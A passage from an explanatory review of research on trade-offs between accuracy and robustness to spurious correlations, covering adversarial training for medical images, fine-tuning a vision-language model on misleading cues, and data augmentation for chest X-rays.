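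To discourage reliance on these patterns, they then used adversarial training, which penalises a network for changing its prediction when an image is altered very slightly. Balanced accuracy on the tissue images fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions it rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. By the same calculation as before, adversarial training is the better choice if more than 37% of future images are corrupted in this way. For retinal scans, the threshold is 24%. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on where people will use the model. They did not try training on corrupted images, which might have achieved the same robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy.

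A similar loss of accuracy appeared in a model that answers questions about pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen-2.5-VL-7b on synthetic pictures with such cues raised its accuracy on cues it had not seen in training from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its performance on ordinary questions by about 14%. The fine-tuning pictures all contained a cue that pointed to the wrong answer, so the model may have learned to rely less on cues that are usually helpful. Adding a warning about misleading cues to the prompt raised accuracy less, from 37.9% to 51.6% on the full set of original pictures, but did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions.

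Sometimes the trade-off seems absent because of how researchers compute average accuracy. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam, a common training algorithm, gave much better worst-group accuracy and slightly better average accuracy than the simpler SGD. That average counts every group equally, so gains in a rare group raise it far more than they would raise an average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

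Adding information can improve both accuracy and stability. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that edits chest X-rays to add signs of a disease. Training a classifier on both real and edited scans largely corrected its reliance on shortcuts and generally improved its diagnoses, including on new scans from the original source. However, each edit added only one disease, so the classifier learned a new misleading association and tended to miss a disease when another was present.

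Giving up accuracy for robustness to one shift also may not protect against another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups, for instance by altering which bird species they contained. PDE had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% under such a shift.
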